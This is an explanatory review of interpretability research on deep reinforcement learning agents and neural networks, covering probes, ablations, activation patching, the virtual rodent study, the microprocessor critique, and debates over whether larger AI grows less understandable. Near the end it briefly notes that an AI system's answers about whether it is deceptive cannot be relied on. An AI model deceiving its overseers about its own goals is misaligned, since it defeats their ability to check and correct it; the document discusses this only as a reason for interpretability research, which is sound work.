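# Interpretability of deep reinforcement learning, and whether greater complexity makes AI less understandable

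## What is there to understand in a trained agent?

Deep reinforcement learning trains artificial neural networks by rewarding the outcomes of their actions instead of showing them correct answers. It produces agents, which are systems that repeatedly observe a situation, act, and observe the result. Engineers have used it to build programs that play video games, backgammon and Go, and they now use it to train language models. Interpretability research tries to explain how such systems come to behave as they do. The field exists because nobody programs an agent's behaviour by hand. Training encodes it in a list of numbers, often millions long, and a person who reads the list learns almost nothing about what the agent will do next or why.

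Researchers disagree about whether this problem gets worse as agents become more complex. The disagreement is hard to settle because "understanding" and "complexity" each have several meanings.

### A network, a corridor and a reward

A neural network is a chain of simple arithmetic. Its basic part, the unit, multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and passes on a single number, its activation. Units are arranged in layers, each feeding the next. Weights stay fixed after training, while activations change with every input. An early and influential example is the network in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013). It takes in the last four screens of an Atari game, shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels, and passes them through two layers of image filters and a layer of 256 units. For each action the game allows, it then outputs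 an estimate of the future reward that would follow.

The T-maze, a standard test of memory, is a much smaller example from reinforcement learning. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025) gives a version with a corridor ten cells long. A cue, visible only in the first cell, shows whether the reward lies up or down at the junction at the far end. The agent walks to the junction and turns, gaining 4 points for the correct turn or losing 0.1 for the wrong one. At each step it receives four numbers: two for the cue (blank after the first cell), one that marks the corridor, and one that marks the junction.

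An agent's policy is the function that turns what it has observed into its next action. Here the best policy is to walk to the junction and turn to the cued side. A network without memory cannot do this, because every run looks the same at the junction; it picks the correct side half the time and averages 1.95 points. The Atari network's four-screen window would not help either, because the cue drops out of it long before the junction. A recurrent network can solve the maze by remembering the cue, the only information from the corridor that it needs. At each step it combines the new observation with its hidden state, a set of numbers (32 in this benchmark) carried over from the previous step, to compute a new hidden state. *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length survey (Murphy, 2024), describes the hidden state as an implicit summary of everything observed so far.

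The reward arrives only at the end, so training needs a way to credit the steps that led there. Many methods use a value function, which estimates how much reward is still to come from a given situation. They usually discount future rewards by multiplying a reward k steps away by γᵏ, with γ between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9 the 4 points are worth 4 at the junction, 3.6 one cell earlier and about 1.4 ten cells earlier. Murphy shows the effect of γ in an even smaller corridor, three cells with a goal at one end. At γ = 0 only the move into the goal has any value. At γ = 1 a step away from the goal can score as well as a step towards it, because the agent can always come back. At γ = 0.9 the shortest route has the highest value.

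The simplest learning rule for values, temporal-difference learning, fits on one line. After a move from situation s to situation s′ with reward r,

V(s) ← V(s) + η [ r + γV(s′) − V(s) ]

where η is a small step size and the bracket is the gap between the old estimate and a better-informed one. On the first lucky run only the value at the junction rises. On later runs the cell before it rises too, because it now leads somewhere valuable, and over many runs the estimate spreads back to the start. The policy shifts towards the actions that lead to higher values.

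A model-free agent has no simulator or search procedure for looking ahead. The Atari network was model-free and learned directly from samples of play. In self-play, an agent trains against copies of itself. TD-Gammon, the backgammon program that Mnih and colleagues took as their starting point, reached a superhuman level this way.

### Why an agent is harder to explain than an image classifier

An image classifier takes in a photograph and outputs a label, so the explanation for the label "cat" has to lie in the photograph's pixels and the classifier's weights. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that explanation methods built for classifiers also run on agents, since a single choice of action is also a step from input to output. But at the junction of the T-maze, the input is a single number switched on, and it is the same number whichever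 way the agent turns. A classifier method applied there can only give the junction as the reason the agent turned up. The real reason is a signal that was last in the input ten steps earlier and is now stored only in the hidden state.

The reason for an agent's action can also lie in the future. *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (2023) uses two versions of the maze to separate memory from credit assignment, which means working out which earlier action led to a reward. In the passive version, the cue is at the start. In the active version, it is to the left, away from the goal, and the agent has to fetch it. That first step left is rewarded only at the end of the run, so an observer who looks at it in isolation sees the agent move away from its reward for no apparent reason. The reason is easy to find in a maze of ten cells, but Mnih and colleagues note that in Atari games thousands of steps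 can separate an action from its reward.

An agent's moves also can't be checked against a list of correct answers. Every training photograph comes with its correct label, so anyone can list a classifier's mistakes, but nobody has recorded the correct move for each step of a game. The agent gets only one number, the reward, which is often zero. The training targets shift too, whereas a classifier's labels exist before learning begins. As the rule above shows, training pulls each value estimate towards a target that contains the network's own estimate of the next situation.

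Finally, an agent produces its own training data. In an example from Mnih and colleagues, if the agent rates moving left as the best action, most new samples come from the left-hand side of the game, and if it switches to preferring right, most come from the right. They worried that this could create runaway feedback, so they damped it by mixing in old experience. Part of the explanation for a trained agent's behavior may therefore lie in the situations it happened to encounter while learning.

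### Four grades of understanding

Thompson (2021), in *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence*, lists prediction, control, explanation and understanding as separate goals of science, and adds that an explanation is always of a phenomenon, never simply of an object. "Explain this agent" is therefore too vague a request, and should be replaced by a question about something the agent does, such as "Why does it turn upward when the cue was up?" An answer to that question can reach any of four grades.

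Prediction means being able to tell what the agent will do. Anyone who watches a few hundred runs of the T-maze can do this without access to the network, but such predictions can fail in situations unlike those observed. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game in which the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. "It goes to the coin" and "it goes right" therefore predicted the same behaviour on every training level. When the experimenters moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran on to the end. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, found that their trained agent collected the coin in 59.13% of altered levels, against 55.50% for a rule that just moves and jumps to the right at random. Two of that paper's five authors worked for a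 company whose proprietary remedy it promotes, but *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) contains a separate replication of the behaviour.

Decoding means reading from a network's activations what the network represents. A probe, a small model trained to read a chosen fact from those activations, might recover the cue from the hidden state in cell six, which watching from outside could not establish. *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability* (2026) reports a similar measurement on recurrent networks trained, without reward, to copy an expert's moves in corridors of 5 to 80 cells. Given a two-way cue, the networks that succeeded carried at least the necessary one bit of information through the corridor and none after the junction. Some carried up to half a bit extra. The measurement shows how much the memory holds, but not how a network keeps the bit intact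 for eighty steps or turns it into a move, or what the extra information is for.

Mechanism means an account of the steps from input to action. For the T-maze, the account might be that the cue pushes one unit high or low, a connection from that unit back to itself holds it there, and the junction signal lets the unit determine which way the agent turns.

Control means changing behaviour through the internals, in the intended way and without side effects. If the mechanism is that simple, forcing the unit low should make the agent turn down. But if the same unit also helps to drive the agent forward, forcing it low would stop the agent in mid-corridor, and a correct account of the mechanism would not have given us control. Interventions on language models have had more surprising results. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*, researchers have switched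 off part of a model and found other components taking over its function. They have also found strong evidence that one part of a model stores a concept, and then changed the model's knowledge of that concept by editing a different part.

The grades are not strictly ordered, because we can have a kind of control over an agent without knowing how its network works. For example, copying the whole hidden state from a run with an "up" cue into a run with a "down" cue, just before the junction, makes the agent go up.

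### A short recipe for an unreadable result

Engineers build trained agents and can inspect every weight and operation in them, but this does not explain how the agents make decisions. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out that fewer than 100 lines of code define a network that can learn to recognise objects, and that students come to understand those lines. After training, the network consists of millions of weights, and nobody can say how such a network tells a cat from a dog or prefers one Go move to another. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) had raised the same puzzle for artificial networks whose full wiring, learning rule and training history were known.

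The T-maze is a small example of the puzzle. The learning rule printed above is complete and is the same for every maze, but we can't tell from it whether the trained network stores the cue in one of its 32 hidden numbers or spreads it across all of them.

Lillicrap and Kording argue that people understand only what they can state compactly. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. No equivalent is known for Go, and players have long tried to distil it into instruction books without much success. Lillicrap and Kording attribute this to a long tail of rules, in which any small set leaves out others that would still greatly improve play. They expect the same wherever a network's knowledge comes from a messy world. Adults know, for example, that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that clowns hold them, and that one in a famous song is red,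 but no principle generates these facts. They therefore advise neuroscientists to study how brains learn and to expect less from studying the result of that learning.

CoinRun gives this advice some support. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's pursuit of it, a result that did not require examining the network's internals. But the experimenters found the fault by watching the agent on altered levels, not from the training recipe.

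Thompson objects that Lillicrap and Kording are describing what people can use today. A theory that one generation of scientists finds unintelligible may become intelligible as tools and concepts improve, and a true explanation may be complicated. Lillicrap and Kording allow for an "intermediate language" in which engineers could one day write a Go-playing network directly, without training. Doing so would be a much harder test of understanding than any of the four grades. Thompson's point about phenomena also somewhat weakens their argument, because a network that is hard to compress as a whole may still have habits that can be described in a few words, such as "runs right".

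### Three senses of complexity

"Complexity" can refer to the size of a network, counted in weights; the complexity of the task, such as how many different situations can arise in it; or the length of the shortest adequate description of what the network has learned. Lillicrap and Kording are concerned with the last sense, which does not follow from the other two. Even in tic-tac-toe, the complexity of the task differs from that of the description. In CoinRun, a deep network is trained on a hundred thousand varied levels of obstacles and enemies, but what the agent learned about where to go can be described very briefly. That description does not cover how it dodges the enemies.

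Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, found a way to put numbers on the gap. Normal training adjusts all of a network's D weights. They froze the random starting weights θ₀ and trained only a short list z of d numbers, which a fixed random matrix P spreads over the whole network:

θ = θ₀ + Pz

They then raised d until the network performed 90% as well as a normally trained one. That value of d, called the intrinsic dimension, is roughly the number of things training has to get right. It also puts an upper limit on how long a description of the network needs to be, because the random parts can be regenerated from a seed.

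| Task | Weights in the network | Numbers that needed training |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 562 | 4 |
| Making a simulated humanoid walk | 166,673 | 700 |
| Playing Atari Pong from pixels | 1,005,974 | 6,000 |
| Recognising handwritten digits | 199,210 | 750 |
| Memorising digits with shuffled labels | 959,610 | 190,000 |

Network size had very little effect on intrinsic dimension. Across twenty digit-recognising networks, the number of weights varied by a factor of 24, but the intrinsic dimension varied by a factor of only 1.33, and some of that was probably noise. Shuffling the labels had a large effect, even with the same images and number of weights. The network in the last row needed only about 750 numbers when the labels were genuine, but about 250 times as many when they were shuffled, because they followed no rule and it had to memorise them one by one.

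The description can even shrink while the network and the task stay the same. In grokking, a network first memorises its training examples and, long afterwards, abruptly begins to generalise to new ones. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the network's internal complexity, measured by description length or a stand-in for it, typically falls as this happens.

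However, a short description isn't necessarily readable. Li and colleagues' 750 numbers for the digit network fit in a 3.2-kilobyte file, while the full set of weights takes up 793 kilobytes. The numbers are distances along random directions in the space of possible weights, and nobody could learn from them how the network distinguishes a 4 from a 9.

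## What is "AI neuroscience"?

"AI neuroscience" is a name for research that studies a trained network much as a brain researcher studies an animal's nervous system. Nobody can tell how an agent works by reading its weights, but researchers can run experiments on it. They can record its units while it acts, damage parts of it, and insert activations they choose to see what happens.

The name comes from Jason Yosinski, Anh Nguyen and Jeff Clune, who worked together on visualising image classifiers. ProQuest lists Nguyen's 2017 dissertation under the title "AI Neuroscience: Visualizing and Understanding Deep Neural Networks". In *AI Neuroscience*, a talk at the University of Maryland, Yosinski (2019) argued that studying these networks takes something like neuroscience, even though people build and train them. A network often has millions of connections, and he held that the resulting computation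 is fundamentally complex, which is also what lets the network master its task. He expected the gap between what people can build and what they can understand to widen. Clune said of these networks in Scientific American that "we are no closer to understanding them than we are a human brain".

Yosinski told Nautilus that some understanding of AlexNet, a well-known image classifier, would require some understanding of its 60 million weights. In practice, AI neuroscience researchers use each method to answer a narrow question about part of a network, and some of the results prove much less than they seem to.

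### Recording units and finding their preferred inputs

Neuroscientists have long recorded from a single nerve cell while showing an animal different images, to find the image that makes the cell fire most. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (Barrett, Morcos and Macke, 2018), a review of methods from both fields, describes the Nobel prize-winning work of David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel as perhaps the most famous example. Hubel and Wiesel found cells in the visual cortex that respond to edges in particular places.

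*Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) describes software that displayed the activations in each layer of a network very similar to AlexNet as it processed a webcam feed. A person could hold up objects and watch which parts of the network responded. One filter in the fifth layer responded to the faces of people, cats and lions, across changes in size, pose and lighting. The training labels had no category for faces, but the network had apparently learned to detect them because this helped it recognise other things.

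An experimenter can also compute a preferred input instead of waiting for it to turn up. Start from some image x, work out how the unit's activation a would change with each pixel, nudge the pixels in the direction that raises it, and repeat:

x ← r( x + η ∂a/∂x )

Here η is a step size and r is a small correction after each step, such as blurring the image or shrinking its pixel values. Without the correction, the search tends to produce extreme pixel values and fine patterns that activate the unit strongly but look like nothing recognisable. The correction makes recognisable objects appear, but it also biases the search towards pictures that people find meaningful, so a picture's clarity is partly a result of the experimenter's choice of correction. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, by Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, surveys this technique, called activation maximisation,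 and its use in debugging networks. It differs from a saliency map, which marks the parts of a given input that most affect the output.

A positive result shows that the unit responds strongly to a certain kind of input, but not that it responds only to that kind. Yosinski and colleagues called another filter in the same layer a dog-face detector, based on the nine training images that excited it most, but it also responded to flowers on a blanket. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) deals with units that have learned several types of feature. The existence of such units is also one reason researchers later turned to sparse autoencoders, which re-express activations as features drawn from a larger learned set.

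In an agent with a memory, a single image may not be enough to excite a unit. Suppose one unit in the T-maze network stores the cue. In cell six the agent observes the same four numbers whichever cue it saw, so searching over that observation can't show what the unit responds to. The experimenter has to search over whole histories instead.

### Decoding with probes

To find out whether the T-maze agent's hidden state holds the cue in cell six, an experimenter runs the agent a few thousand times and saves the 32 hidden numbers, h, and the cue from each run. She then fits a probe, here a weight for each number and a constant, so that w·h + b is positive for "up" and negative for "down". She tests the probe on runs she left out of the fitting. Guessing would be right half the time, so if the probe is right nearly every time, the cue can be read from the hidden state.

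Neuroscientists decode facts from recordings of many nerve cells in the same way. Barrett and colleagues explain that neuroscientists look at many cells together because cells with no clear preference are common and, as a group, often carry a good deal of information about the task. A probe can therefore find information that a search for preferred inputs would miss.

A successful probe shows that a simple model can extract the information from the hidden state h, but not that the network uses it. The agent's action and next hidden state depend on h only through the network's own weights. Suppose that, for some direction v in the space of hidden states, Wv = 0 for every weight matrix W that multiplies h. Adding any amount c of v to h then does not change what the agent does, but the probe has its own weights and can recover c perfectly. In real networks Wv is seldom exactly zero, but if it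 is close to zero, adding v changes the agent's behavior very little, and a probe can still recover c.

Unused information can easily build up as a by-product. The T-maze agent's hidden state might drift a little with each step, so that a probe could decode which cell the agent is in, even though the agent only needs to detect the junction. A probe can also succeed by decoding something that merely correlates with its target. In CoinRun's training levels, the coin is always at the right-hand end, so a probe for the coin's location would work as well on a network that represents only the end of the level as on one that represents the coin. Distinguishing the two networks would require testing them on levels where the coin is elsewhere.

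Sometimes a probe computes a fact itself instead of reading it from the network. A large enough probe could calculate a ball's speed from the Atari network's first layer, because four successive screens contain enough information to do so. Experimenters therefore prefer small probes and compare the result with the same probe fitted to an untrained network. If training hasn't raised the accuracy, the probe is poor evidence that the network learned the fact. A failed probe is also weak evidence that the network didn't learn it, since the network might store the fact in a form that a simple probe can't read.

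### Lesions and stimulation

Interventions directly test whether a network uses a given unit. In an ablation, the counterpart of a brain lesion, an experimenter clamps a unit to a fixed value and measures how much worse the network performs on the same inputs. The result depends on the value chosen. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) reports that clamping units in image classifiers to their average activation reduced performance more than clamping them to zero.

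If ablating a unit disrupts an agent's behaviour, the behaviour depended on that unit in some way, but the disruption doesn't show what the unit did. A T-maze agent that turns the wrong way after an ablation may have lost its memory of the cue, or it may still have the memory but be unable to act on it. If the behaviour doesn't change, the unit may be idle, or another unit may do the same job.

In stimulation experiments, researchers instead try to produce behaviour. Neuroscientists can now do this precisely with optogenetics, which makes selected nerve cells respond to light. The most careful version in artificial networks is activation patching. The experimenter records an activation in one run, inserts it at the same place in a second run that differs in some chosen respect, and checks whether the second run now ends like the first. Copying the T-maze agent's whole hidden state is one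 example, and copying its 32 numbers one at a time narrows down where the cue is stored. If copying a single number is enough to switch the turn, that number carries the difference between the two runs.

Steering is cruder than patching but often more practical. The experimenter averages the hidden state over many "up" runs, subtracts the average over many "down" runs, and adds a multiple of the difference to the hidden state while the agent is walking. If the agent then goes up more often, this difference has a causal effect on its choice. But adding a large multiple can put the network into a state it would never reach by itself, and its behavior there may have little to do with how it normally works. Patching reduces this risk because the inserted value comes from a real run.

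### The virtual rodent

Ethologists study how animals behave freely, and their methods suit agents well because an agent's actions form sequences that extend beyond any single input. In *Deep neuroethology of a virtual rodent*, Merel, Aldarondo and colleagues (2019) combined these methods with recordings, lesions and stimulation.

The simulated rat's body was based on measurements of real rats. It had 38 controllable joints and tendons and a small camera on its head. One network learned four tasks by reinforcement learning: running along a corridor with gaps in it, collecting orbs in a maze, climbing out of a bowl-shaped valley, and touching an orb twice, 800 milliseconds apart. The network's inputs did not include a task label, so it had to infer the task from visual input. It had a recurrent core, trained to estimate future reward, and one to three policy layers, which turned the core's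 output into movement.

The researchers first analysed behaviour alone. They described each moment with 60 numbers for posture and movement, plotted similar moments close together and labelled the clusters by hand. Running, jumping, rearing, climbing and spinning formed separate regions. Quick movements were similar across tasks, while slower patterns of movement differed more.

They then compared the behaviour with the activations using what neuroscientists call representational similarity analysis. They sorted the moments into 50 groups, averaged a layer's activity over each group, and made a table of how similar the averages were for every pair of groups. They made a second table in the same way from the body's movements. The more closely the two tables match, the more the layer's activity is organised around movement. In the policy layers, activity during the same behaviour was fairly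 similar across tasks and changed within fractions of a second. In the core, it varied more between tasks and changed over 1 to 10 seconds. The researchers inferred that the core selects a strategy for the task and the policy layers carry it out using movements shared across tasks.

As with a probe, agreement between two tables doesn't show what the network uses, so the researchers intervened. Clamping 64 units in the last policy layer disrupted a spinning jump that the rodent used to reach the orb. Clamping units in the core left the jump intact, but the rodent sometimes missed the orb. To stimulate a layer, they overwrote its units' memory with the average activity recorded during a spin. This sometimes produced extra spins, depending on the rodent's posture and what it was already doing, and worked more reliably in layers closer to the muscles.

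This work achieves decoding and some unreliable control. It also recovers a division of labour that the designers had partly built in by training the core to estimate reward and the policy layers to choose movements. Merel and colleagues see this as support for the methods, because it gave them a known answer to check against. They did not explain how the units of a policy layer produce a jump, beyond finding that the units become active one after another in a repeatable order.

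The experiments depended on a degree of access that is impossible with an animal. Barrett and colleagues point out that researchers can record every unit in a network at once, know every connection, make precise lesions, and look up everything the network has ever seen and the process that set its weights. David Bau, who studies network internals at Northeastern University, calls this access a luxury. Experimenters can also repeat a run exactly by fixing the random choices, which is impossible with a real rat because it remembers the first trial. If they alter one activation in the repeated run, any change in behaviour must come from that alteration.

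### Could the methods explain a chip?

It is hard to judge whether neuroscience's methods lead to understanding by testing them on a system that nobody understands. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried them on the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor that engineers understand completely and whose main circuit has 3,510 transistors. A near-identical chip ran the Atari console whose games Mnih and colleagues' network later learned to play.

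Their simulation reproduced every transistor and wire. They treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours" and simulated ten seconds of each without player input. They also said in advance that successful methods should lead towards the kind of explanation an engineering student can give of how the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, and sends numbers from its registers to an arithmetic unit, which contains adders made of logic gates, which are made of transistors.

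| Method | Result | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Force one transistor permanently on | 186 transistors were essential to only one game | Transistors perform simple functions, such as parts of an adder, and none is specific to a game |
| Record one transistor | A few responded strongly to the brightness of the latest pixel | The five examples had no direct connection with that brightness |
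| Average the activity in a region | Rhythms that resemble brain recordings and differ between regions | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Test whether one region's past helps to predict another's future | Some true influences, but in Pitfall none from the accumulator to the registers | The accumulator does affect the registers |
| Reduce all activity to six components | Some components followed the clock and the signal for reading or writing memory | Both signals are real, but finding them explains little about how the chip processes information |

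The lesions were particularly misleading. Forcing a transistor on had no effect in 1,565 cases and stopped all three games in 1,560. The other 186 transistors stopped only one or two games, and a researcher who knew nothing about computers might have taken them for "Donkey Kong transistors" or "Space Invaders transistors". The six components show the limits of decoding, because the signals that Jonas and Kording found do matter to the chip, but finding them brought the researchers no closer to the adder.

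They conceded that the test was narrow. The chip spent the ten seconds starting up its games, so the data missed much of what it can do. They also warned against generalising too freely from a processor to a brain, which is noisier, far more parallel and the product of evolution.

### Do units with a clear preference matter more?

Morcos and colleagues tested an assumption behind much single-unit work, that the units worth studying are those with a clear preference. They took an index of selectivity from neuroscience,

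selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is a unit's average activation for its favourite class of image and μ_rest is its average for all the others. A unit that averages 0.9 for cats and 0.1 for everything else scores 0.8. One that responds equally to everything scores 0. They calculated the index for the units of three image classifiers, the largest with 50 layers, and then ablated the units to see how much each one mattered.

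A unit's selectivity was a poor guide to how much the network depended on it. In a small network for handwritten digits, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage done by removing it was only 0.095. In an 11-layer network for small photographs, the correlation was −0.428, so removing the more selective units tended to do less damage, an effect that came mostly from the early layers. In the 50-layer network, removing selective units did no more damage than removing others. Morcos and colleagues got similar results with mutual information, which also picks out units that carry a little information about many classes. As with probes, then, measuring the information in a unit doesn't show how much the network depends on it.

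These were image classifiers, and Morcos and colleagues measured preferences only for whole classes. They left open whether units that respond to simpler features would behave differently. Barrett and colleagues also report a follow-up that measured each ablation's effect on the class it harmed most, rather than on overall accuracy. It found a significant but weak correlation, with a magnitude of about 0.22. Some highly selective units were critical for one class, but many others were unimportant. Thompson's point that an explanation is always of a phenomenon also applies to lesions, because a unit's importance depends on which effect is being measured.

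Other ablations in the same study were more useful. As units were removed, networks that had memorised shuffled labels lost accuracy faster than networks trained on real labels. Morcos and colleagues had expected this because memorising needs a longer description and so takes up more of the network, which makes a random ablation more likely to remove something needed. The result fits Li and colleagues' finding that shuffled labels raise a network's intrinsic dimension. Across 192 networks with various training settings, robustness to ablation correlated with accuracy on new images at 0.914. Random ablations can therefore help predict how well a network will perform on new images, but they don't explain how it works.

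### Replies, and the case for guessing first

Merel and colleagues replied that the methods' supposed failure in the microprocessor study was partly a misdirection, because neuroscientists developed those methods to study sensation and action in real brains, often with brain architecture in mind. On this view, a network that learned to control a body is a fairer test than a chip designed by a few engineers. Jonas and Kording had anticipated this objection. They noted that brains also have modules that switch their inputs and outputs, and rhythms that may act as clocks, so they saw little reason to expect the methods to work better on brains.

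The virtual rodent gives Merel and colleagues some support, since lesions to its network separated aiming from jumping, a more sensible division than the one between Donkey Kong and Space Invaders. But nobody has a full account of the rodent's network to compare with theirs, so nobody can say how much the methods missed. The chip is less like a brain, but it is a stricter test of the methods because its workings are fully known.

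Researchers still compare language models with brains. Quanta Magazine's 2025 article on why these models are so hard to understand describes methods inspired by neuroscience. When one component of a model is disabled, the remaining ones can take over its function. Brains have a similar ability, plasticity, which Jonas and Kording list among the reasons that lesions in animals are hard to interpret. But Barrett and colleagues note that artificial networks don't communicate in spikes and learn by a procedure that is not biologically plausible, and they consider it an open question whether networks and brains use similar representations. This is a bigger problem for researchers who use networks to explain brains than for those who only want to explain the networks.

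The strongest reply concerns how Jonas and Kording used lesions. They damaged each transistor in turn and recorded only whether a game drew its first frame, without knowing beforehand what any of the transistors did. They acknowledge that lesions would have been far more informative if they had controlled the code the chip was running, and that they could have looked for an adder if they had known that processors contain them.

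An experimenter who suspects that some wires form an adder could have the chip add 3 and 1, which are 011 and 001 in binary. If a certain wire carries the 1 from the first column to the second, holding it at zero should change the answer from 4 to 2. It should not affect 2 plus 1, which involves no carrying. An ordinary lesion would show only that something had broken, but this experiment tests a prediction specific enough to be proved wrong, and success on many sums would be evidence for a mechanism. Patching can test a trained agent in the same way. If one hidden number stores the T-maze cue, changing it in cell six should reverse the agent's turn without affecting its walk to the junction.

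The hard part is finding the right hypothesis to test. A textbook provides one for the chip, and a few minutes' thought about the task is enough for the T-maze. But Jonas and Kording warn that a brain has an enormous number of possible models, and that if the brain isn't simple, guessing and testing may never find the right one. The same may be true of a network trained on a harder task, even if an experimenter can record every unit and repeat every run.

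## Why might AI become less understandable as it grows more complex?

Yosinski's forecast of a widening gap between what people can build and what they can understand is the conclusion of a short argument:

1. Harder tasks need more complex computation.
2. Engineers will keep training larger networks on harder tasks.
3. The means of understanding networks grow more slowly than the networks do.
4. So the gap widens.

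In the abstract of his 2019 talk, Yosinski assumed that understanding of AI grows slowly, and most of the later dispute has been about that assumption. He thought a wider gap between AI's complexity and our understanding of it would slow progress towards more competent AI and bode poorly for a society increasingly run by algorithms that people don't understand. But he spent the talk on research aimed at narrowing the gap, so he evidently thought this was possible.

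### The gap and the share

The number of unexplained parts in a network can rise even if understanding grows faster than the networks do. Suppose researchers can explain 5 of a network's 10 parts, and some years later can explain 80 of the 100 parts of a larger network. The network is ten times larger and they can explain sixteen times as many parts, so the share explained has risen from half to four fifths. But the number of unexplained parts has also risen, from 5 to 20.

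In symbols, if a network has B parts and researchers can explain a share s of them, the gap is

G = (1 − s)B

and it shrinks only if the unexplained share, 1 − s, falls by a larger factor than B grows. For the 100-part network, researchers would have to explain more than 95 parts to leave a smaller gap than before.

The right measure depends on the purpose. An auditor looking for a fault that could be in any part now has 20 places left to search instead of 5. Someone who wants to explain typical behaviour will care more about the share, at least if the parts contribute about equally. The parts of a real network don't, and it isn't obvious what to count as a part.

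In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, reported that the company had used sparse autoencoders to find over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial language model. He believed that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. On those figures, Anthropic had found about 3%, though the billion is a guess. Finding a feature is also only decoding. Explaining mechanism requires finding circuits, which are groups of features that carry out steps of a computation. Amodei wrote that researchers had found only a small number of circuits by hand and that he expected a model to contain millions.

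### Do larger networks and harder tasks need longer explanations?

Yosinski inferred the complexity of a network's computation from its number of connections. Li and colleagues' measurements are evidence against that inference, because the number of weights had little effect on how many numbers training had to get right. Engineers will very probably keep building larger networks, but a larger network may not need a longer description if the task stays the same.

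If AI becomes less understandable as it grows more complex, harder tasks would have to be the reason. Li and colleagues' results loosely fit this, since training had to get far more numbers right for Pong than for balancing a pole. But a task can contain a vast number of situations and still have a short solution. A table of the sums of all pairs of ten-digit numbers would have about 10²⁰ entries, while the rule for adding column by column and carrying takes a few lines. A network that had learned the rule would be much easier to describe than one that had memorised the table.

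Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, thought that recognising things in photographs has no such short solution. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, quote him from a 2018 interview: if there were simple rules for deciding whether an image contains a pedestrian, it would have been "a solved problem ages ago". This is good evidence that no short rule exists in the terms programmers were using. A network might still follow a fairly short rule stated in features that nobody had thought of. (Whether engineers have to give up accuracy to get an interpretable model is a separate question.)

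### When the recipe is learned too

Lillicrap and Kording's advice to study how a network learns would be harder to follow for the "AI-generating algorithms" that Clune (2019) proposes in *AI-GAs*. These algorithms would learn nearly everything that engineers now design by hand. Clune names three pillars: learning the network's architecture, learning the learning algorithm, and generating the environments in which agents train.

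For the T-maze, an outer process would decide how many hidden numbers the network has and how they connect, look for a learning rule to replace the hand-written one for values, and invent the mazes. An inner process, the agent's own learning, would run inside each of these arrangements, and the outer process would keep the ones that worked. Clune suggests judging an environment useful if it is neither too easy nor too hard and if agents with experience of earlier environments learn it faster than beginners do.

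He argues for this route partly from history. Computer vision researchers once designed by hand the features a program should look for, but from around 2012, networks that learned their own features outperformed programs that used hand-designed ones. He expects the same to happen with architectures and learning rules. He also cites evolution as proof that a simple process can eventually produce human intelligence, though it took an enormous amount of computation. He thought it more likely than not, with high uncertainty, that AI-generating algorithms would reach general AI before hand-building did.

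Clune accepted that his approach would make AI harder to understand. Engineers who build a system piece by piece will know more about what each module learns and why, whereas his approach is more likely to produce "a very large black box". The hand-written code might be even shorter than today's training code, but it would search for a way to train the agent instead of training it directly, so it would reveal less about the agent that people want to explain. Clune thought this extra opacity might hardly matter, because hand-built systems may become very opaque too. The networks of 2019 were already inscrutable, and they were tiny compared with what general AI will probably need. He expected people to learn a great deal about such systems eventually, perhaps after many years, but wrote that for safety it is critical to understand them around the time that very powerful AI first appears.

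He also saw ways his approach could help. Separate runs would produce many different intelligences, and by comparing them researchers might learn which features an intelligent system needs and which are incidental. He thought that if such an intelligence is truly general, its efforts to learn and ours should let us communicate, even if it seems alien at first. Training it partly on material from the internet might make this easier.

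That reply answers a worry about communication, but an agent that can talk may still be unable to explain itself. Hendrycks and Hiscott, in the AI Frontiers version of their essay, note that drivers often can't say why they chose one parking space over the one beside it. Amodei adds that asking an AI system whether it is deceptive is a little like asking someone whether they are a terrorist. The answers may be worth something, but nobody should rely on them. Talking could make an agent's behaviour easier to predict without making its mechanism any easier to understand.

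### Olah's curve

Chris Olah, one of the first researchers to try to reverse-engineer neural networks systematically, thinks that networks become easier to understand over part of the range as they grow more powerful. Evan Hubinger (posting as evhub, 2019) described this view in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* after much discussion with Olah, who called the account pretty accurate. Olah imagines a graph with a model's strength on the horizontal axis and its interpretability on the vertical axis.

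The interpretability curve starts high, because anyone can read the coefficients of a simple model such as a linear regression. It falls for moderately capable networks. Olah argues that these can't express the concepts they need, so they rely on confused ones that don't quite match anything real. As networks get stronger, their concepts become clearer and the curve rises until about human-level performance. It then falls again because the concepts, though still clear, become increasingly alien.

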